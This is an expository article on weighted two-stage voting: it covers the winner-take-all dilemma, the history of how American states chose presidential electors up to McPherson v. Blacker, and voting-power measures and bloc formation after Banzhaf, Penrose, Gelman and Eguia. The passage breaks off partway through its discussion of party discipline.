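# How groups with voting weights choose to cast them, and what their choices do to the collective decision

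## Groups, weights and internal rules

In a two-stage weighted vote, the voters belong to groups, and each group has a fixed number of votes, called its weight. The members of each group vote first. Each group then divides its weight between the options, and the option with more weight wins. American presidential elections work roughly like this, with states as the groups, and so do many votes in parliaments, with parties as the groups.

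The collective decision depends a good deal on how each group converts its members' votes into a division of its weight. A group can give all its weight to the option its majority prefers, split it in proportion to its members' votes, or do something in between. In some institutions, the groups choose these rules themselves. Each group then does best by giving all its weight to its majority's option, but when every group does this, all of them can be worse off than under some other set of rules. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) proved this under very general conditions in *The winner-take-all dilemma*, and their model is the easiest introduction to the subject.

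The best-known case is the Electoral College, the 538 electors who choose the American president. Each state sets its method of appointing electors in a law passed before Election Day, according to the National Archives' *Distribution of Electoral Votes*, and the weights for 2028 run from 3 for the smallest states to 54 for California. Forty-eight states give all their electors to the statewide winner. The Congressional Research Service's *The Electoral College* (2026) adds that Maine and Nebraska also count results by congressional district.

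Political parties face the same choice. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, parties in the British Parliament tell their members how to vote through a written instruction called the whip. A party can also let its members vote freely. Each party decides this for itself, and the same vote may be free for one party but not for another, according to the vote-tracking site TheyWorkForYou.

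National ministers in a council are a third case, if each minister represents the majority at home and casts all the country's votes the same way. The Council of the European Union gave every member state a fixed number of votes from 1957 until a new system took effect on 1 November 2014, according to its *New method of calculating a qualified majority in the Council* (2014). Most EU laws now need the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population, according to the Council's *Qualified majority*. A single set of weights doesn't describe this two-part test, so the simple model fits today's Council only loosely.

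Some groups cannot choose how to cast their votes. The International Monetary Fund requires every executive director who represents several countries to cast all of those countries' votes as a unit, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Governance*.

### The model

There are two options, labelled +1 and −1. A group's vote margin, written θ, is the share of its members who prefer +1 minus the share who prefer −1. It lies between −1 and 1. A margin of 0.2 means that 60% of members prefer +1 and 40% prefer −1. The group's weight, written w, stays the same however its members vote.

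An internal rule is a function φ that takes the members' vote margin θ and returns the margin by which the group splits its weight. Suppose a group has weight 50 and its rule returns φ(θ) = 0.2. Then 30 votes go to +1 and 20 to −1, and the group adds 50 × 0.2 = 10 to the lead of option +1. The 2023 model has one condition for a rule: more support for +1 among the members must never reduce the weight that +1 receives, so no member can gain by voting against their real preference. The condition still allows some odd rules, such as one that splits the weight evenly unless two thirds of the members agree.

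Three rules matter most:

- The winner-take-all rule is φ(θ) = sgn θ, where sgn (short for "sign") equals +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The whole weight goes to the option that the majority prefers.
- The proportional rule is φ(θ) = θ. The weight divides exactly as the members did.
- A mixed rule is φ(θ) = a · sgn θ + (1 − a) · θ, with a somewhere between 0 and 1. The group awards the share a of its weight by winner-take-all and the rest proportionally.

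In a group with weight 10 and a margin of +0.1, 55% of members want +1. Winner-take-all divides the weight 10 to 0, and the proportional rule divides it 5.5 to 4.5. The mixed rule with a = 0.5 gives φ = 0.55, which divides the weight 7.75 to 2.25. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022) used this mixed rule in the working-paper version of *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*. The district rule is similar, but it sets aside a fixed amount of weight for the group's overall winner instead of a fixed share.

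A rule profile is a list stating which internal rule each group uses. Once the profile and the margins are known, the decision d follows from one sum over all the groups:

d = sgn( w₁φ₁(θ₁) + w₂φ₂(θ₂) + … + wₙφₙ(θₙ) )

If the sum is positive, +1 wins; if it is negative, −1 wins; and if it is zero, a fair coin decides. The popular vote, a direct majority vote of all individuals regardless of group, is calculated similarly, as the sign of the sum of each group's population times its margin θ. The proportional rule therefore reproduces the popular vote when the weights are proportional to the populations. When some groups have more weight per head than others, the two results can differ.

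### Three groups with weights 10, 8 and 5

Let groups A, B and C have weights of 10, 8 and 5 and populations of 10, 8 and 5 million. Opinion in A leans slightly towards +1, opinion in B is strongly for −1, and opinion in C leans towards +1. The last three columns of the table give each group's contribution to the sum under three rule profiles.

| Group | Weight | Margin θ | Members who want +1 | All winner-take-all | All proportional | Only A proportional |
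|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +0.1 | 55% | +10 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 8 | −0.8 | 10% | −8 | −6.4 | −8 |
| C | 5 | +0.2 | 60% | +5 | +1 | +5 |
| Total | 23 | | about 40% | +7 | −4.4 | −2 |

When all three groups use winner-take-all, the sum is +7 and option +1 wins by 15 votes to 8. Yet only 9.3 million of the 23 million people want +1 (5.5 million in A, 0.8 million in B and 3 million in C). Under winner-take-all, a group's vote depends on which option its majority prefers but not on the size of that majority, so the nine in ten members of B who want −1 have no more effect than a bare majority would.

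Under the proportional rule, the sum is −4.4, so option −1 wins, as it would in a popular vote. If all three groups use the mixed rule, the sum is 11.4a − 4.4, so option +1 wins when each group awards more than about 39% of its weight by winner-take-all.

Suppose A alone turns proportional. It gives 5.5 of its 10 votes to +1 and 4.5 to −1, so the sum becomes 1 − 8 + 5 = −2 and A's own majority loses. For +1 to win, A would have to give it more than 6.5 votes. A's votes now represent its members more faithfully, but 55% of those members lose a vote they would otherwise have won. A single state or party that reforms in this way faces the same difficulty.

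The winner-take-all result in the table is an inversion, meaning that the option preferred by fewer individuals wins. This requires narrow majorities on one side and a lopsided majority on the other. To estimate how often it might happen by chance, suppose there are three groups of equal size, and every margin from −1 to 1 is equally likely in each group, independently of the others. The groups then divide two against one three quarters of the time. In one sixth of those cases, the lone group's margin is larger than the other two combined, so the popular vote goes its way. The chance of an inversion is therefore 3/4 × 1/6 = 0.125. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) reports the same figure, using the term "referendum paradox" for an inversion.

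Inversions also happen in real electorates, which are less tidy. By the Congressional Research Service's count, different candidates won the popular vote and the Electoral College in the US presidential elections of 1876, 1888, 2000 and 2016. Two other elections are debatable. In 1824 no candidate won a majority of electors, so the House of Representatives chose the president, and 1960 could reasonably be added to the list.

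Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2019), in *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*, tested whether four inversions in two centuries could be put down to bad luck. They fitted statistical models to state results from 1836 to 2016 and simulated many thousands of elections. When the two candidates finished within one percentage point of each other in the popular vote, about 40% of the simulated elections were inversions. That share hardly changed from one historical period to another, which suggests that inversions depend more on the two-stage structure than on the politics of any one era.

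Besides winner-take-all, Geruso and colleagues point to three other causes of inversions: the two electors every state gets regardless of size, rounding in the number of electors, and the gap between the residents a census counts and the people who vote. Inversions would therefore remain possible even if every state divided its electors proportionally.

### What a group gains from a rule

An inversion occurs in a single vote, but a group has to choose its rule before it knows how its members or anyone else will vote. It therefore needs a way to judge a rule over all the votes that might take place.

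Kikuchi and Koriyama count +1 for each member who gets the preferred option and −1 for each member who does not. If +1 wins, the average over the group's members is θ, and if −1 wins it is −θ. Both cases fit in the product θ · d. The group's payoff, written π, is the expected value of that product:

π = E[θ · d]

In the example, a win for +1 is worth +0.1 to A, −0.8 to B and +0.2 to C, and a win for −1 reverses the signs. B has far more at stake than A and C combined.

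Kikuchi and Koriyama show in the working paper that if a group's payoff is π, the chance that a member gets the option he or she prefers is (1 + π)/2. A payoff of 0 means a 50% chance, and a payoff of 0.25 means 62.5%. A group that maximises its payoff therefore maximises its members' chance of getting the option they prefer.

The counting assumes that all members care equally about the result. If some care more than others, θ can stand for what the group as a whole gains from +1 minus what it gains from −1, and the incentives stay the same. The assumption that each group acts for its average member is a more serious simplification, because the legislators who write a state's election law may care more about which party wins.

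In the 10-8-5 example, assume again that all margins are equally likely and independent. When all three groups use winner-take-all, any two outweigh the third, so the differences in weight have no effect. A group's majority loses only when both other groups oppose it, which happens one time in four. The average size of a margin is one half, so each group's payoff is 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 0.25. The table compares this profile with three others.

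| Rule profile | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All winner-take-all | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| All proportional | 0.358 | 0.262 | 0.162 |
| Each group contributes 5θ | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| A returns to winner-take-all, B and C still contribute 5θ | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

In the third profile, A uses the rule φ(θ) = θ/2, B uses φ(θ) = 5θ/8 and C uses φ(θ) = θ. Each group then adds 5θ to the sum, so the margins count equally despite the different weights. Kikuchi and Koriyama obtained the same two payoffs, 0.250 and 0.271, for three groups with other weights.

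A rule profile is Pareto dominated when some other profile makes at least one group better off and no group worse off. The winner-take-all profile is Pareto dominated in this example, because all three groups do better when each contributes 5θ. The all-proportional profile does not Pareto dominate it. Switching to that profile helps A a great deal and B a little, but C's payoff falls from 0.250 to 0.162, so C would have good reason to refuse the change. Pareto dominance is a stronger criticism of a profile than a lower average payoff, because the groups can move to a better profile without any of them losing.

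If the groups agreed on the third profile, each could gain by being the only one to break the agreement. The last row of the table shows what happens if A returns to winner-take-all while B and C keep to the agreement. A puts 10 votes behind its majority's option, and B and C can never cast more than 10 against it, so A decides every vote. A's payoff rises to 0.5, and the members of B and C are left with the odds of a coin toss. Breaking the agreement alone would also raise B's payoff, to 0.48, and C's, to 0.375.

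Game theorists call a choice weakly dominant when it is never worse than any other choice, whatever the others do, and is sometimes better. Winner-take-all is weakly dominant for any group with no more than half the total weight, because putting more weight behind the option its majority prefers can only help that option win. The dominance is weak because the choice sometimes makes no difference. In the first example, if C alone had turned proportional, the sum would have been 10 − 8 + 1 = +3, and +1 would still have won. Winner-take-all is not weakly dominant for a group with more than half the weight, because its majority's option would also win under a mixed rule close enough to winner-take-all, so neither rule is ever better than the other.

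The two ideas together make a prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and spend longer in prison than if both had kept silent. Choosing winner-take-all corresponds to confessing. A group that gives it up alone risks what happened to A, and a group that keeps it while the others give it up does better still. All three groups would prefer the third profile to the first, but none can reach it by changing only its own rule.

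## How American states came to give all their electors to one candidate, 1789 to 1892

Article II of the US Constitution gives each state as many electors as it has senators and representatives in Congress. The state appoints them "in such Manner as the Legislature thereof may direct". The Constitution therefore fixes each state's weight but lets its legislature choose the internal rule.

In the early elections, state legislatures used three main methods to choose electors. Some appointed the electors themselves. Some divided the state into districts, and the voters of each district elected one or a few electors. Others held one statewide vote for the full list of electors, then called the general ticket. A party with a statewide majority could normally elect its whole list, so the general ticket amounted to winner-take-all. Legislative appointment also usually gave all of a state's electors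 to one side, but to the side with a majority in the legislature, which didn't always have a majority among the voters.

The table shows how many states used each method.

| Election | States voting | Legislature | Districts | Statewide ticket | Mixed methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1796 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1800 | 16 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1824 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
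| 1832 | 24 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| 1836 | 26 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Some of the mixed methods were elaborate. In Massachusetts in 1789, the voters of each district nominated two candidates and the legislature picked one. In 1796, Tennessee's legislature named citizens of each county to choose the electors.

Counts of the legislatures that chose electors in the first elections differ slightly. In his history of the states' methods in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1892 ruling *McPherson v. Blacker*, Chief Justice Melville Fuller counted nine for 1796 instead of seven. The lower figure treats Georgia and Kentucky as states where the people voted, as Thomas Jefferson did when he listed every state's method for the journalist James Callender in October 1799.

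### Influence for citizens or advantage for a party

One explanation for the spread of the statewide ticket is that states wanted more influence for their citizens. Maryland lost influence in 1796 by dividing its electors. About 53.5% of its voters favoured John Adams over Jefferson, and its districts produced seven votes for Adams and four for Jefferson. (Each elector then cast two votes, and one of the ten voted for both men.) Maryland therefore gave Adams a lead of three votes, when a statewide ticket could have given him a lead of ten.

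The other explanation is that the party in control of a legislature wanted all the electors for its own candidate. Both motives would lead to the statewide ticket if that party expected to win the statewide vote. If it expected to lose, a legislature that put its citizens' influence first would still keep the statewide ticket, but one that put its party first would appoint the electors itself or divide the state into districts.

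Neither motive would have mattered much if electors had used their own judgement, as the framers expected. Fuller wrote that experience soon showed that electors simply carried out the will of whoever had chosen them.

Party calculation influenced election rules even before the first presidential election. The Federalists, who supported the new Constitution, controlled Pennsylvania's legislature in 1788 and rushed through a law to elect the state's eight members of Congress on a statewide ticket. Months earlier, the Federalist Thomas Fitzsimons had written that they could get a good method from the current assembly but not from another one, according to *Partisan Politics and the Laws Which Shaped the First Congress* (2022). He was writing about seats in Congress, but the legislature also chose a statewide ticket for presidential electors.

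New York's legislature couldn't agree on how to choose the state's electors for 1789. The lower house offered to choose them in a joint vote or to share them with the senate. The senate insisted on a full veto, time ran out, and New York cast none of its eight votes.

### The election of 1800

In 1796 Adams, a Federalist, beat Jefferson by 71 electoral votes to 68. Jefferson led the Republicans, whom historians now call Democratic-Republicans. The two men faced each other again in 1800. Virginia, Jefferson's home state, had more electors than any other state and still chose them by district.

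On 12 January 1800, Jefferson wrote to James Monroe, a political ally in Virginia, about whether the state should stop choosing its electors by district. He wrote that everyone agreed districts would be best if all the states used them. But ten states chose their electors in the legislature or on a statewide ticket, and as long as they did so it was "folly & worse than folly" for the other six not to do the same. The majority in each of the ten states took all of that state's electors, and its allies could add any they won in the districts of the other six. Jefferson concluded that the minorities in those six states would in effect appoint the government.

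He also described the choice as one between 16 large districts, one for each state, and 137 small ones, one for each elector. He thought small districts would probably represent the people's varied opinions more exactly. But if some states voted as a single unit and others by small districts, the result could be very different from what the whole people would decide if they met together.

Jefferson was describing much the same dilemma as in the three-group example above. He thought it would be better if every state used districts, but he still wanted his own state to give them up.

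Virginia's legislature adopted the statewide ticket in that session, and Fuller says it did so on Jefferson's advice. The law was to last at least until a constitutional amendment set a uniform method. New River Notes' *Republican Party Committee of Correspondence, in Virginia 1800* recounts that Jefferson's supporters met in Richmond on 23 January and planned a committee of five to notify the men they had picked as electors. Virginia's change fits both explanations, because it gave all the state's electors to its majority and Jefferson's party expected to be that majority.

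Other parts of Jefferson's letter fit only the party explanation. He reported that New York's Republicans were so sure of winning the next state legislature that they wanted it to choose the electors, and would accept neither districts nor a statewide ticket. New Jersey's Republicans were just as confident and took the same view. On 4 March he wrote to James Madison that the states other than Pennsylvania, New Jersey and New York split about evenly, and that control of New York's legislature depended on the twelve seats New York City would fill in April. A statewide ticket would have given New York's voters just as much weight, so the Republicans can't have rejected one to increase those voters' influence.

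Massachusetts, Adams's home state, responded in June. Its legislature replaced the district vote with a joint ballot of its two houses. By Jefferson's count, the people had chosen 7 of the state's 16 electors at the previous election and the legislature had chosen the other 9, partly because it chose the elector in any district where no candidate won a majority. The new method removed any risk that a district would elect a supporter of Jefferson. A statewide popular vote for a slate of electors would also have kept the state's electoral votes together, while leaving the choice with the voters. Fuller recorded no motive for the change, but party advantage explains it better than a wish to increase citizens' influence.

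Jefferson's party won the New York City election and with it the next legislature. On 7 May 1800 Alexander Hamilton, a leading Federalist, wrote to Governor John Jay asking him to recall the outgoing legislature, which the Federalists still controlled, and have it let the people choose electors by district. He wanted Jay to tell the legislators openly that unless they acted, the presidency would probably pass to "hands hostile to the system heretofore pursued". The plan would have divided New York's voting weight so that the Federalists could keep part of it.

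Jay did not act on the proposal. All twelve of New York's electors voted for Jefferson, who finished with 73 votes to Adams's 65. (Jefferson's running mate, Aaron Burr, also had 73, so the House of Representatives decided between them.) If districts had given Adams five of New York's electors, he would have beaten Jefferson 70 to 68.

In Pennsylvania, the old election law had expired, and different parties controlled the two houses of the legislature. The senate held out until the lower house accepted a bargain under which the state cast eight votes for Jefferson and seven for Adams. Pennsylvania's 15 electors changed the margin between the candidates by one vote. Either house could have given the state far more influence by yielding to the other, but that would have hurt its own party.

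### The end of districts and legislative appointment

Massachusetts kept changing how it chose electors. It used a statewide ticket in 1804, legislative appointment in 1808, districts in 1812, legislative appointment in 1816 and districts in 1820, then settled on the statewide ticket in 1824. Changes in party control are a more likely cause of these switches than the citizens' interest in influence, which stayed the same throughout, although Fuller listed the methods without giving reasons.

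About three days before the 1812 poll, New Jersey's legislature repealed the law that let the people choose the state's electors and appointed them itself. All of the state's electoral votes went to DeWitt Clinton. Critics complained that a large majority of the voters would have given them to James Madison, the sitting president.

Madison's account of why states gave up districts is closer to the influence explanation. In a letter to the Virginia lawyer George Hay on 23 August 1823, he wrote that the framers had mostly, and perhaps only, had districts in mind (reprinted in Burin 2017, *Picking the President*). He said states later turned to the statewide ticket and legislative appointment as "the only expedient for baffling the policy of the particular States" that had done so first. He supported a constitutional amendment to require districts.

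Madison also thought that voting by district would help to hold the country together, whatever it did to any one state's influence. He wrote that states voting as units were "a string of beads". If they voted by district, a district that disagreed with the rest of its state could side with like-minded districts elsewhere, and he thought these ties would weaken parties based on geography.

Madison's account needs some caution because he wrote it long after the events and had been close to them. Jefferson, for example, had asked Monroe to treat the letter of January 1800 as meant for Madison too. Fuller's history of the Constitutional Convention also suggests that the delegates agreed less about districts than Madison remembered. They declined to take up a plan for voters to choose electors in districts. They then adopted and later dropped a plan for state legislatures to appoint electors,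 and finally let each legislature decide how its state would choose them.

Madison and Jefferson both presented the change as a defence against what other states were doing. In the model, however, winner-take-all is weakly dominant, so a state doesn't need that reason to adopt it. The other states' example may instead have made politicians more willing to give up a method they considered fairer.

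Illinois, Kentucky, Maine and Tennessee all gave up districts between 1824 and 1832, and New York used them only once, in 1828. Maryland was the last to change, after the election of 1832. For most of these states, the dates alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations, because a party that expected to carry its state would gain from the statewide ticket, and so would its supporters.

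Public opposition also contributed to the decline of legislative appointment. Bonhorst, Fitzgerald and Soifer (2023), in *Gaping Gaps in the History of the Independent State Legislature Doctrine*, describe growing national opposition to letting legislators choose electors, with heated disputes in 1800 and again from 1824 to 1826 over whether the practice was constitutional. A party that controlled a legislature had little reason to give up a power that guaranteed it every elector, so public pressure must explain a good part of the change. South Carolina's legislature kept choosing electors through the election of 1860.

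### Michigan's districts and *McPherson v. Blacker*

By 1890 every state used the statewide ticket. Michigan normally voted Republican for president, but Democrats won temporary control of its government in that year's elections. In May 1891 they passed a law that divided the state's 14 electors by district. Each of the 12 congressional districts would elect one. The six eastern districts together would elect one more, as would the six western districts, so no elector would depend on the statewide vote. Bonhorst and colleagues write that the law was meant to dilute Michigan's Republican vote in the Electoral College.

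The influence explanation can't account for this law. Like group A in the earlier example, Michigan gave up winner-take-all while every other state kept it, and its usual majority stood to lose part of the state's weight. The Democrats had little to lose, because they didn't expect to win any electors under a statewide ticket.

Republican candidates for elector sued Robert Blacker, Michigan's secretary of state. They argued that Article II requires "each State" to appoint electors, so the state must act as a single body and can't divide the choice among fourteen districts. They also relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, which reduces a state's representation in Congress if it denies male citizens the vote in certain elections, including those for presidential electors. Michigan's voters were choosing all of the state's electors when the amendment took effect, and the Republicans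 argued that it made their right to do so permanent.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 17 October 1892, three weeks before the election. Fuller reasoned that a choice made through districts is still the state's own act because the legislature has directed it. He pointed out that members of Congress elected by district also represent the whole state. He held that the Fourteenth Amendment protects the right to vote as state law defines it and doesn't bind states to one method of choosing electors. State practice since 1789 settled any remaining doubt, because legislatures had used all the methods and nobody had successfully challenged their power to do so. Fuller stressed that the Court was ruling on the legislatures' power, not on which method was wise.

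Bonhorst and colleagues object to much of Fuller's history, arguing that he left out extensive evidence that the framers meant the people to choose the electors, as well as the later campaigns against legislative appointment. Their objection concerns the power of legislators to appoint electors themselves. They agree with him on the question in the Michigan case, which was whether a state could choose electors by district. Many states had used districts in the first decades, and nobody before this lawsuit had read the Constitution as requiring a statewide ticket.

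Michigan's districts gave five electors to the Democrat, Grover Cleveland, and nine to the Republican, Benjamin Harrison. Cleveland won the presidency by far more than five electoral votes. Michigan went back to the statewide ticket for the next election, and no state adopted districts again until Maine did in 1969.

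## Voting power and the gain from voting as a bloc, 1946 to 2011

Jefferson and Madison argued about the influence of states but had no way to measure it. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed a measure in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at the same one independently in the 1960s. Both defined a voter's power as the chance that the other votes are split evenly enough for that voter to decide the result.

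Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, calculated a voter's power by counting, among all the combinations of votes a group could cast, those in which that voter could change the result by switching sides. Three voters, for example, can vote in eight ways. Each can change the result in four of the eight, when the other two disagree, so each has a power of 0.5. With five voters the figure is 0.375, and with nine it is 0.273.

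Counting every combination equally amounts to assuming that each voter independently flips a fair coin. Banzhaf didn't think people vote this way. He wanted to measure only the power the rules give a voter, not disadvantages that come from other people's opinions, such as being a Republican in a solidly Democratic state. New York's highest court accepted the approach when it ruled against two plans for weighted voting on county boards. It held that a board must support such a plan with a computer analysis of each member's power.

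The political scientist Douglas Rae judged voting rules in 1969 by how often people get the option they want, as Barberà and Jackson note in *On the Weights of Nations* (2006). If all voters flip fair coins, this measure is equivalent to Banzhaf's:

power = 2 × (chance of getting the preferred option) − 1

Under majority rule, nine voters each have a power of 0.273, so each gets their preferred option about 64% of the time. The model's payoff π is related to a member's chance of success in the same way, so when votes are coin flips, a group's payoff is the average power of its members.

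When opinion is lopsided, power and success can be very different. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the example of a committee in which 90% vote yes. Those members get what they want, but no single vote changes the outcome.

### The square-root law

In a majority vote, a voter's power is the chance that everyone else ties. Suppose there are n voters, where n is odd, and let k be half of the other n − 1. The others tie when exactly k of them choose each option, and the chance of that is

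(2k)! / (k! · k! · 4ᵏ) ≈ 0.8/√n

The exclamation mark means a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to the one given. The approximation comes from Stirling's formula for large factorials.

The square root arises because n coin flips typically leave one side ahead by about √n votes. The range of likely leads widens in proportion to √n, so the chance of any particular lead, including a tie, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Increasing the number of voters a hundredfold, from 101 to 10,001, therefore cuts each voter's power to about a tenth, from 0.08 to 0.008.

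Now suppose that many groups each give their whole weight to their majority's option. A member decides the final result only by deciding the group's vote when the group's weight also decides the final vote. The chance that the group decides is roughly proportional to its weight w, so

power of a member ≈ constant × w/√n

If weights are proportional to population, members of large groups have more power than members of small ones. Under the square-root law, giving everyone equal power requires each group's weight to be proportional to the square root of its population. Penrose concluded that a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million.

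The law works less well with only a few groups, because a group's chance of deciding the vote can differ greatly from its share of the weight. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi give an example in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), with four groups whose weights are 12, 9, 6 and 2. Any two of the three larger groups can outvote the rest, so the larger three have equal power and the smallest has none. In the Electoral College, by contrast, treating a state's power as proportional to its number of electors causes an error of less than 10% for every state.

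Banzhaf applied the measure to the Electoral College using the 1960 census. New York had about 74 times Alaska's population, so a New Yorker was about one ninth as likely as an Alaskan to decide their own state's result. But New York had 43 electors and Alaska 3, which more than made up for this. Overall, a New Yorker had 1.8 times the power of an Alaskan and 3.312 times that of a resident of the District of Columbia, who had the least.

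Banzhaf blamed winner-take-all for this inequality. In a bloc of three voters, each member has a 50% chance of controlling three votes, which is worth 1.5 votes on average, compared with one vote for a person voting alone. The same calculation gives 1.9 votes for a member of a bloc of five and 2.5 for a member of a bloc of nine. By this measure, Virginia, the largest state in 1800, had the most to gain from giving up districts.

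Changing the rule in every state would shift the advantage to voters in small states. Under the proportional rule each voter moves w/n of an electoral vote, which is larger in small states because they have more electors per head. Banzhaf calculated that an Alaskan would then have over five times the power of a Californian or a New Yorker. Under a district plan the ratio would be more than two and a half.

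The square-root law aims at equal power, but weights can also be chosen to maximize the total payoff for all citizens. Barberà and Jackson show that if groups vote as blocs and their preferences are independent of one another, a group's best weight is the average margin by which its majority outnumbers its minority. Take three countries with one, one and three citizens, who all vote by flipping coins. Weights of 1, 1 and 3 let the largest country decide everything, although it usually splits two to one. Weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 raise the average total payoff from 1.5 to 1.75. For large groups of independent voters, this rule again gives weights proportional to the square root of population. If every country instead consists of the same number of like-minded blocks, whatever its size, the average margin grows in proportion to population, so proportional weights are best. Ballesteros, Mena and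 colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* by looking for the weights that bring the result closest to that of a referendum. They use a model from the physics of magnets to describe how voters influence one another. Of two groups of equal size, the one whose members influence each other more should have more weight, because its majorities tend to be larger.

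### Why a bloc gains and the whole assembly loses

Legislators can choose whom to vote with more easily than citizens can choose which state they vote in. Penrose's *Graph and Tabulated Data* (1946) is a manuscript graph and table of the share of decisions that "resolute blocs" control. Even a small bloc can control many decisions if everyone else votes by coin flip. Suppose 200 people among 10,000 always vote the same way. The lead among the other 9,800 is rarely as large as 200, so the bloc's side wins about 98% of the time.

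Gelman studied blocs whose members first vote among themselves and then all support the winning option. In the model's terms, they replace the proportional rule with winner-take-all. In his examples, nine voters each decide by coin flip.

| Blocs | Power of a bloc member | Power of a voter outside | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
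| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |

In the single bloc of three, a member decides the bloc's vote when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 1/2. The bloc decides the final vote when the six outsiders split 3–3 or 4–2, which happens in 50 of their 64 combinations. The member's power is therefore 1/2 × 50/64 = 0.391, well above the 0.273 of a voter in an assembly without blocs. An outsider decides the final vote only when the other five outsiders split 4–1 against the bloc, which happens with probability 5/32, or 0.156.

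The members gain less in total than the outsiders lose, and Gelman explains why this holds for blocs in general. However people vote, more of them get what they want when the majority wins. Majority rule therefore gives the highest average chance of success and, under coin-flip voting, the highest average power. Blocs lower the average by turning small differences into large ones. A 10–8 split inside a bloc becomes 18–0 in the final vote, and sometimes this produces an inversion, in which the side with fewer supporters overall wins.

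Everyone's power can fall at once because the total isn't fixed. If a lottery picked one of the nine voters to decide alone, each would have a power of only 1/9, or 0.111.

#### The best size for a bloc

Suppose m voters form a bloc in an assembly of n, and nobody else does. A member's power is the product of two chances:

(chance that the member decides the bloc) × (chance that the bloc decides the vote)

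A larger bloc decides the final vote more often, but each member decides the bloc's position less often. In an assembly of 625, a member of a bloc of 35 has a power of about 0.11. A member's power is only about 0.06 in a bloc of 5, because the bloc rarely decides the vote, and about 0.05 in a bloc of 301, because the bloc nearly always decides the vote but one member rarely sways the bloc.

To find the best size, Gelman approximates both chances. A member's chance of deciding the bloc's vote is about 0.8/√m, as in any group of m voters. The bloc decides the overall vote if the lead among the other n − m voters is smaller than m. That lead approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(n − m). If m is small compared with n, the standard deviation is close to √n, and the bloc's chance of deciding is about 2Φ(m/√n) − 1, where Φ(x)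 is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x.

Now let x = m/√n, so that m = x√n. The product becomes

power ≈ 0.8 · n^(−1/4) · (2Φ(x) − 1)/√x

Only the last factor depends on the size of the bloc. Setting its derivative to zero gives

4x · f(x) = 2Φ(x) − 1

where f is the height of the normal curve. At x = 1.4 both sides are about 0.84, so the best bloc has about 1.4√n members. Each member's power is then about 0.57/n^(1/4), compared with 0.8/√n without blocs. In an assembly of 625, that means a bloc of 35 and about three and a half times the power of a member voting alone.

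A bloc need not be exactly the best size, because a member's power changes fairly little near the maximum. At x = 1 or x = 2, a member has about 95% of the maximum power. An even-sized bloc never gives its members more power than a bloc with one fewer member, because its members can tie, and a bloc of two gives them no gain.

#### When everyone does it

The gain from forming a bloc depends on the other voters staying apart. Suppose all n voters form n/m blocs of size m. Each voter has a chance of about 0.8/√m of deciding their bloc's vote, and each bloc has a chance of about 0.8/√(n/m) of deciding the outcome. Multiplying these gives each voter a power of about 0.64/√n, a fifth less than the 0.8/√n they would have without blocs. The loss is the same for any bloc size, as long as the blocs are large and there are many of them.

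Blocs can also combine into larger blocs. At the extreme, voters form blocs of three, those blocs combine in threes, and so on up to the whole assembly. Each level halves a voter's chance of deciding the outcome. With 729 voters there are six levels, so each voter's power is 1/64, or about 0.016, roughly half of what it would be under simple majority voting.

Gelman calls this a prisoner's dilemma in which, unusually, joining forces is the selfish act. A voter who refuses to join a bloc cooperates with the assembly as a whole.

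The nine-voter table also shows why Gelman expected blocs to be unstable. Starting without blocs, three voters can raise their power from 0.273 to 0.391 by forming one. This lowers the other six to 0.156, but they can rise to 0.250 by forming two blocs of their own. All nine voters are then at 0.250 and would gain by dissolving the blocs and returning to 0.273. Any three would then have the same reason to form a bloc again.

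Gelman suggests that this could cause political instability even if nobody's preferences ever change. This is a conjecture. It assumes that voters look only one move ahead, and proving it would require further assumptions about which agreements they can make. The cycle also requires voters to move freely between groups. American states have fixed memberships, and winner-take-all has proved very durable there.

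Unequal preferences limit which blocs make sense. A voter who joins a bloc of three gains power only if the other two are reasonably likely to disagree, since otherwise the newcomer rarely decides how the bloc votes. Gelman finds that when weights are equal, it is enough for each of the three to have between a 21% and a 79% chance of voting yes. A large group of people who nearly always agree gains no power by forming a bloc.

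### When legislators accept party discipline

Parties, however, usually consist of people who tend to agree. Gelman's result makes this puzzling only if legislators want to cast the deciding vote. Jon Eguia assumed instead that they want the assembly to make the decisions they prefer. *Voting blocs, party discipline and party formation* (Eguia 2011) studies when members accept party discipline in an assembly with two existing parties. *Endogenous Parties in an Assembly* (Eguia 2011) studies which parties form when nobody belongs to one at the start.

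Discipline can benefit everyone who accepts it, even those who sometimes vote against their wishes. *Endogenous Parties in an Assembly* (Eguia 2007), the working-paper version of the second article, gives an example with five legislators, A to E, and three proposals. Only C and D support the first, only B and C the second, and only B and D the third. If everyone votes freely, all three fail by 2 votes to 3. If B, C and D agree to follow the majority among themselves, all three pass. Each of them then wins twice instead of once, but has to vote once for a proposal he or she opposes. A and E lose all three votes, which they would have won under free voting.

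A party's discipline is an internal rule, and it can be stricter or laxer. In Eguia's model, each bloc sets a threshold r of at least one half. If a share r or more of the members agree, everyone votes with them. Otherwise, members vote as they like. In terms of the vote margin θ, the rule is

φ(θ) = sgn θ if |θ| ≥ 2r − 1, and φ(θ) = θ otherwise

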